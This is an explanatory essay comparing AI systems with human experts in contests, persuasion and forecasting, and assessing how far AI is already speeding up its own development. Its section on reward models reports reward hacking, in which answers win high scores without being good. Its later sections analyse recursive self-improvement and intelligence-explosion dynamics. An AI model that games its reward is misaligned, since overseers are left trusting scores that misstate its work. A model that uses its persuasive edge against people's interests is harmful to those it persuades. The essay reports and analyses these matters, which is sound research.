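People have to find or write these problems unless the model can write them itself. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both proposes and solves programming tasks, and a computer runs the code to check that each task is valid and has a definite answer.

There are three kinds of task. Suppose a program reverses a list and doubles each number, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 6, 4, 2. In the first kind, the solver is given the program and the input and has to predict the output. In the second, it is given the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. In the third, it is given several inputs and their outputs and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. Valid tasks go into a collection, which the model uses as examples when it proposes new ones.

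The name means that reinforcement learning uses no outside training problems. The model has already had ordinary training on text, so it starts with much more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did.

Absolute Zero is closer to recursive self-improvement than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because its model proposes its own tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's questions came from people. Choosing training problems is part of the method for building AI, and a model that gets better at proposing useful tasks may get better at training itself. But people designed the three kinds of task, the rules for checking them and the algorithm that updates the weights. The model cannot add a fourth kind of task or replace the algorithm, so it still learns within a fixed method, though it determines more of its own training data.

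### Learning from experience, and tasks without a checker

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for using such methods much more widely. According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), they expect AI to move beyond learning solely from human data and to learn from its own interactions and observations. An AI that learns this way can discover that something works even if nobody has tried it before.

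This training depends on feedback that is cheap, quick and hard to game. A computer can check a number or run a short program for almost nothing. Paying experts $100 an hour to spend an hour marking each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have cost more than $500 million. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and the result may still depend on luck. People also disagree about what makes a good essay or a fair law, so spending more on marking would not settle which mark is correct.

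A common substitute is a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people or another AI system would prefer. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and used it to make DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, more helpful on general questions. But training against a reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which answers earn high scores without being good. DeepSeek found that using these rewards for longer could cause this problem, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It did not use them for mathematics or programming.

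Reinforcement learning could still help with uncheckable tasks if skills learned on checkable problems carry over. There is some evidence that they carry over between subjects. Yang's 20 models had trained mainly on mathematics, most with little or no physics. The 16 whose starting models usually finished in time all became more reliable at physics, gaining about three percentage points on average. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also did well on graduate-level science questions. However, these tests all have answers that someone can mark, so they don't show whether the skills help where no clear answer exists.

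DeepSeek's R1-Zero remained limited in writing and open-ended questions, and its answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix these problems, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, trained further on writing and other general tasks, and used the reward models, so the better writing cannot be credited to practice on mathematics.

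*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a language model to propose follow-up research to a scientific paper, a task with no automatic checker. It compares the model's ideas before and after training, using three language models as judges. These judges can be used many times at low cost, but all three may choose ideas that merely sound good, and someone still has to do the research to find out whether an idea works.

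## Comparisons with human experts outside games

Programming and mathematics contests are a natural test for models trained on checkable problems, because official judges can mark people and models on the same questions. Many contestants have also prepared for years, unlike the people whose next-token predictions were compared with GPT-3's.

### Programming and mathematics contests

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 teams of university students had five hours to write programs that solved 12 problems, and only a fully correct program earned credit. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. OpenAI said that the system received the same PDF of problems and the same five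 hours as the students, and that an official ICPC judge marked its programs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, competing remotely under the contest's rules, solved 10.

OpenAI's system solved only one more problem than the best human team at the ICPC. The human entrants were also students, and many of the best competitive programmers have left university. Both sides had five hours, but each ICPC team has three people and one computer, whereas a company can run many copies of a model at once.

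The evidence from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for students under 20, is weaker. Contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. According to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had scored 42.

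The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. Xiaohongshu says that the organisers graded its model's proofs and that the rules banned human help. People could not even choose among several solutions the model had written, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). However, the companies had not disclosed enough about their computing or number of attempts for outsiders to compare the systems.

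Seven of the 666 students also scored 42, so the models tied with the best humans and were not superhuman in the strict sense. The contest could not have shown superhuman ability, because 42 is the maximum score and someone able to solve far harder problems would score the same. The investor Deedy Das said he gave the same problems to four other AI systems and all four got full marks. This was his own test, but it suggests that the olympiad has become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

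### Scores without a human comparison

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a student can find in a few hours, unlike most problems in mathematical research. Asharq Al-Awsat cites a study in which every model tested scored below 10% on 25 private research problems. However, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) observes that language models can now solve important open problems. Both findings can be true, since a model can solve some research problems while failing most of a particular set.

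Neither finding shows how models compare with mathematicians, because that requires a human score on the same problems. The hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, is Tier 4, which contains research-level problems from many fields. A model that solved 90% of them would probably beat any mathematician working alone for a day, since nobody knows all those fields well, but it might still lose to a team of specialists with a month for each problem. The 90% score alone therefore would not show that the model is superhuman.

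A model that solves even 3% of a collection of open problems, such as the questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, has done something people had not. But some of these problems have attracted little attention, so solving one may show only that the model attempted it, not that it is better than an expert who spends a week on the problem.

### Are people already near the limit?

Even with a fair human comparison, there may be tasks at which nothing could do much better than people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess gives a misleading impression of how far AI can surpass humans. Chess rewards fast calculation, which they think matters in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, such as forecasting and persuasion, they think that much of the error is irreducible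 because it comes from randomness in the world, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, especially when the trained people work in teams and have simple automated tools. A critique on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, counts both predictions among those that are already false or soon will be.

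In forecasting, a standard measure of error called the Brier score makes the idea of a limit precise. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event and *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If *q* is the best probability anyone could give with the information available, the average squared error is

E[(*p* − *y*)²] = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Only the term (*p* − *q*)² depends on skill, so if *q* is 0.7, even a perfect forecaster has an average error of *q*(1 − *q*), or 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an error of 0.22 and could improve by only 0.01, while someone who says 40% has an error of 0.30 and could improve by 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on how close trained people's forecasts already are to *q*, and nobody can observe *q* directly.

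### Persuading people in text conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or a language model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

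The researchers gave the humans a good chance. One group was made up of top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

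| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from comparing them only with the AI conversations in the same experiment. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and none of these estimates was higher than the AI average.

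Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

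The experiments provide strong evidence that AI can outperform even elite debaters under these conditions. Speed also mattered for persuasion in a text chat, though Narayanan and Kapoor believed it does not matter for most real-world tasks. The chat software may have slowed the human persuaders unnecessarily, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The debaters might have closed some of the gap with simple tools for retrieving facts. Experienced negotiators or politicians might also have done better, and people may respond differently to a friend than to a stranger.

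The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

This still doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier experiment with charitable donations, because people often give to charity voluntarily and the sums were small. Persuading someone to give away 21 pence is very different from persuading them to hand over their savings. But the results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. The AI changed opinions about 50% more than champion debaters did, so the debaters can't have been close to the limit of what a short text conversation can achieve.

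The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who responded about the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The researchers had registered the four experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. They worked at universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute, not at the companies whose models they tested.

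### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared AI programs with professional forecasters since 2024. For its spring 2026 tournament, it combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best programs, or bots, into another. The teams answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Typical tournament questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

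The table combines this result with earlier ones from *AI forecasting in 2026*. A negative score means that the professionals were more accurate.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
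| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In less than a year, the professionals' lead shrank so much that it could easily have been due to chance. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, although Metaculus considers the team comparison more reliable because luck has more influence on a ranking of many individuals.

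Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs finished second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, writes in Telling the Future that recent tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

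ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a stronger comparison group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

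Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the design of the comparison supports its objection. *Not So Fast* also points out that some AI systems may simply copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. When GPT-4.5 saw these prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

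*The copier line* used 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench to test how much information the systems added to market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of entries, since a few out of 527 would look better by luck. So an AI could match superforecasters on these questions without any information beyond what the market price already reflected.

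Some developers do seem to have beaten the markets. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This result is hard to dismiss, but many people bet on such markets and only the most successful attract attention, so it is a poor guide to how well AI forecasters do in general.

The prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters, especially teams, has held so far. Bots narrowly lost the direct comparison with a professional team, which included questions outside geopolitics. In the superforecaster comparison, AI at best matched the humans. But we would also expect parity if AI forecasters were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level in 2026.

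### How much better could forecasts get?

A moderate AI lead could also be hard to detect. Suppose *q* is 70% for every question, an AI always says 70% and a human team always says 60%. The AI's average lead in Brier score is 0.01, but on any single question it is 0.07 ahead if the event happens and 0.13 behind if it doesn't. The average lead would need about 340 independent questions to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but its 99 questions would leave similar uncertainty about a small difference.

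In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers evidence that there is little room to improve on top forecasters. Daniel Reeves, who believes they are near the limit of possible accuracy, co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets for sports results and films' box-office receipts. The markets had only 3–6% less error than simple statistical models, which suggests that the remaining error might be irreducible.

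Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep matches uncertain, for example by limiting how much teams can spend on players. In the sports data, the markets improved on a 50% guess by about 0.04 in Brier score. Metaculus's professionals improved on it by 0.13 on a different set of questions, mostly about geopolitics. World events are evidently more predictable than close matches, though this doesn't show how much further forecasts could improve.

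He estimates that the best possible AI would, on average, move a market's probability for an event that goes on to happen from 50% to between 54% and 62%. He bases these rough calculations on analogies, including how far chess programs have surpassed grandmasters. He gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans. Whether four to twelve percentage points is "meaningfully" better depends on the use. It would hardly matter to someone planning a holiday, but an investor with that advantage on thousands of bets could become very rich.

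AI forecasts could also matter a great deal without being more accurate than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Uneven ability across tasks

Even within forecasting, success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. A conditional forecast estimates how one event would affect another, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. The Metaculus Cup also covers only about four months, so it can't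 test forecasts years ahead.

A model's score also depends on the software around it, often called a harness, which may search for documents, divide up the work or combine several answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots, using various language models with the same simple prompt, and none reached the top ten. The overall winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research before each forecast and combined the results of repeated runs. A low score may therefore be due to a poor harness rather than a weak model, and a high score may depend on a harness that would not help with other tasks.

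The same issue arises with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Running every model in a standard harness gives the fairest comparison between models, while a harness designed for one model better shows what that model can do with help from its developers. If a model does well only in a harness designed for it, people may have supplied part of the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

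Reliability is another reason that a single score can mislead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures task difficulty by how long skilled people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times in five. For illustration, suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

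*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *t*/8).

The model's 50% horizon is eight hours, but its 80% horizon is only two, and it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about five minutes. The eight-hour figure is more useful if someone can easily check the work, because the model can try again. Even the two-hour figure is too optimistic if a mistake could go unnoticed and cause serious harm. Neither horizon shows whether the model is superhuman, because people also fail at some eight-hour tasks, and a comparison would need their success rate too.

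The available comparisons are probably not a fair sample of intellectual work. Researchers tend to choose tasks with clear scores, which are often the easiest to use for training. A list of AI's wins may therefore overstate its general ability.

An average score can hide the tasks an AI does badly. Suppose an AI is twice as good as the best expert at five tasks and one-fifth as good at five others. Its average is 110% of the expert level, but it is worse than the expert at half the tasks. If a job requires all ten, a person still has to do five of them or correct the AI's work. This AI is superhuman at particular tasks but far from superhuman at nearly all of them. It therefore meets only the most modest of the three claims about what AI can do without first redesigning itself. It could still transform the job, because one person might do the other five tasks for several AI systems at once.

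## How much AI has contributed to building better AI

Many of the most capable systems in these comparisons date from 2025 and 2026, when AI companies were already using language models to write code and run experiments. The date of a result, and how much AI had helped to build AI by then, therefore partly determine whether the result shows what AI can do without recursive self-improvement.

### Which results came before AI assistance

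AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017, before any language model could write useful code. GPT-3, which predicted text far better than the people Shlegeris and colleagues tested, came out in 2020. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI later came to write most of that company's code. From 2021 to 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code much as people did at any technology company, and then they began to copy short snippets from chatbots. Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025, when it released Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code itself. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%.

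If other companies followed a similar path, AI research assistants contributed almost nothing to the superhuman results in board games and poker or to the contests at next-token prediction. The programming and mathematics contests of 2025 took place during the transition, and outsiders don't know how much AI contributed to the models that competed. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that out-persuaded champion debaters, came out in early 2026, so Claude had probably written much of the code used to develop it. No result from a leading company's model in late 2026 can count as free of AI assistance.

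Most of the results from before AI helped to build AI come from narrow systems. AI has increasingly helped to build broad systems, which are better evidence about whether AI could become superhuman at nearly everything.

People usually remain in charge of the method when AI helps in this way. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, is a step closer to recursive self-improvement. It uses language models to rewrite and improve programs. Weston and Foerster list it as an example of algorithm or architecture self-modification, the category just below recursive self-improvement on their scale. They wrote in late 2025 that people still did most AI research.

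### Why the share of AI-written code is not a speed-up

Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines merged into its production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from other automatic tools, so people may write well under 20%. Outsiders cannot check the company's figures from public data.

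The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Much of Claude's code therefore seems to be in addition to what people would have written without it. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but if nobody would have made them without Claude, they didn't speed up the next model's development by four years.

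Even when AI does replace human work, the gain depends on how much of the whole job it speeds up. If coding takes a fraction *p* of research time and AI removes a fraction *q* of that, research becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (1 − *pq*).

If coding takes 30% of research time and AI removes 80% of that, *S* is 1/0.76, or about 1.32. If AI removed all the coding time, research would be only about 1.43 times as fast. This calculation uses a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole program.

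These figures are upper limits, because they assume the rest of the work takes no longer than before. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. If the extra reviewing took up another 10% of the original research time, the speedup would fall from 1.32 to 1.16. But models now help with much more than coding. If AI saved 80% of the time on 90% of the work, research would be about 3.6 times faster.

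Asking researchers directly avoids the problem of counting lines, but their estimates may be inaccurate. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, points out that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also objects that the risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

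### AI as a researcher

Some of Claude's work is on training methods, which bears more directly on recursive self-improvement than writing ordinary software does. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to speed it up by 4 times.

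Anthropic calls this superhuman, but compares it with a skilled researcher working for at most a day, not with the best specialists working with no time limit. The company also warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be taken as the gain in real training. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern in companies' published tests, where models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging.

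A more open-ended test, also from April 2026, was about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

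Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

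But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A model with this record could be very useful as a second opinion and still direct research worse than the person it advises. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 64% as evidence that AI is contributing to AI progress but don't mention the second result. This omission makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

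Anthropic agrees that people are still better at judging which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. It argues that this may not hold AI back much, because ideas as important as the transformer come years apart and most progress in between is incremental. Weston and Foerster put more weight on such breakthroughs. They say people reached past ones after many intermediate results and dead ends, and that AI still needs others nobody has found.

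### How much faster AI development has become

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to place its R&D work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

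Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so "leads" does not mean that Claude decided what the company should study. The index also measures who did the work, not how quickly, so the increase could have accompanied a large speed-up or a small one.

METR published better evidence on speed in November 2026, in a review based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and reports that METR attributes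 most of the acceleration, though probably not all, to AI. Anthropic's own estimate, published six weeks earlier with Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR is independent and saw data that no outsider had seen before, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The result also depends on which models one counts. According to thezvi, one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

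Growth in staff and computing does not easily explain a doubling. Both were already growing quickly before October 2025, and steady growth normally produces steady progress. They could explain an acceleration only if they had started to grow faster or if the same resources had become more productive for some other reason.

Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would have worked at 1.4 times its old pace, and a year's progress would have taken about 17 months. If the speed-up was instead at the top of METR's range and AI was responsible for all of it, the same progress would have taken three years. In either case, people could have built the models of late 2026 without AI's help, but more slowly. This would be wrong if AI had supplied ideas that people would not have found, but according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that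 AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### What computing and human research contributed

AI progress before 2025 came mainly from more computing power and better methods. In his 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that software had accounted for about half of the progress of the previous five years. He counted better training algorithms, better data and better ways of prompting models as software.

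Cunningham and colleagues collect more recent estimates that allow a rough check. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute", which is about 13.5-fold a year if computing grows 4.5-fold. Because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

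ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 0.58.

On these figures, computing contributed about 58% of the progress and algorithms 42%. The division is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho's 2026 estimate for all stages of training is tenfold a year, which would lower computing's share to about 40%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which would raise computing's share to 79% or 62%, respectively.

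People did nearly all the research behind the algorithmic part, but they also needed computing to do it. In 2024, about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development went into the final training of its models. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year over roughly the same period. Better methods therefore depended on both more researchers and more experiments, and nobody has a reliable way to separate their effects.

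Much of the progress credited to better algorithms may have come from better data. Beren Millidge has argued that most of it did, and the advances that Weston and Foerster describe usually paired a new method with a new dataset. For example, AlexNet, an early success of deep learning, relied on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion, because improvements may also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI alone is enough to make progress speed up, even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay the same. In their basic model, this happens when

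*a* + *bc* > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The letter *a* is the direct effect of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency on further yearly improvement, and it reflects whether new ideas are getting harder or easier to find. The same gain also makes AI *b* per cent more capable, and each 1% increase in capability raises the yearly improvement by *c* per cent because better AI does more of the research.

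The threshold is 1 because something twice as efficient must improve by twice as much each year to keep the same percentage growth. Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.6. The total is 0.78, so when efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement rises only 1.72-fold and percentage growth falls by about 14%. If AI became more useful in research and *c* rose to 1, the total would be 1.1, so the yearly improvement would rise 2.14-fold with each doubling and percentage growth would increase. If these elasticities stay constant, the total is the exponent *r* in the growth equation that Ord discusses.

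To compare the model with real data, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows 2.7-fold. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both tripled each year, and so had grown in proportion. On that assumption, the loop sustains itself only if a 6.5-point gain makes research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

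Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI made no difference to productivity then, and the staff estimate of a fourfold gain is right, productivity rose by about 9% per point. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and even so the increase is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining over this period, though they expect AI's contribution per point to keep rising.

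The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research inputs only tripled, the threshold would fall below 8% per point, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%. The calculation is therefore some evidence that the loop was too weak on average, but it gives little information about how strong the loop was by late 2026.

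### Why a self-sustaining loop might still not explode

In the simplest models, capability becomes infinite at a finite date whenever *r* is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

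Capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then, so the time per round must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if no round can take less than three months, perhaps because training a large model takes at least that long, only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period, however much each one improves capability. If each round doubles capability, growth eventually settles at one doubling every three months.

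Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over more research, then continue at a faster exponential rate, and finally level off at some limit. That could still be dangerous, because a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. He also warns that nobody can tell from measurements over a limited period whether an explosion is under way, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels of capability not yet observed.

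The loop could weaken long before any such limit if something other than AI labour becomes scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues consider several ways this could happen. If AI produces a thousand promising ideas but a company has enough computing to test only ten, another thousand ideas would help little. An attempt to estimate how well extra labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive. AI may also speed up only part of the process, such as coding, and the remaining steps would then limit the gain.

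Better algorithms may also need more computing to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training computing. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until *T* grows as well. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, that algorithms have improved most for the largest models, fits a milder version of this. But researchers may simply have looked for algorithms that suit large models because computing was growing, in which case AI could look for other kinds.

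AI's success might keep computing power growing, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which train better AI. This loop doesn't require AI to do any AI research, so in principle progress could speed up without recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense. The loop still depends on chips, electricity and public consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

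### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic also said that year, in *When AI builds itself*, that "we are not there yet" on recursive self-improvement. The two statements are consistent because that article uses the term only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

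| What "recursive self-improvement" requires | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI contributes something to building better AI (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*) | Yes, for about a decade |
| AI improves the methods for building AI and gets better at improving them as a result | To some extent, but people still directed the work |
| AI alone is enough to make progress accelerate (Cunningham and colleagues, who call this self-sustaining acceleration) | Probably not on average up to mid-2026, with great uncertainty since |
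| AI designs and develops its successor without people (Anthropic) | No |

Much of the disagreement over whether the loop has begun is therefore about which row people have in mind.

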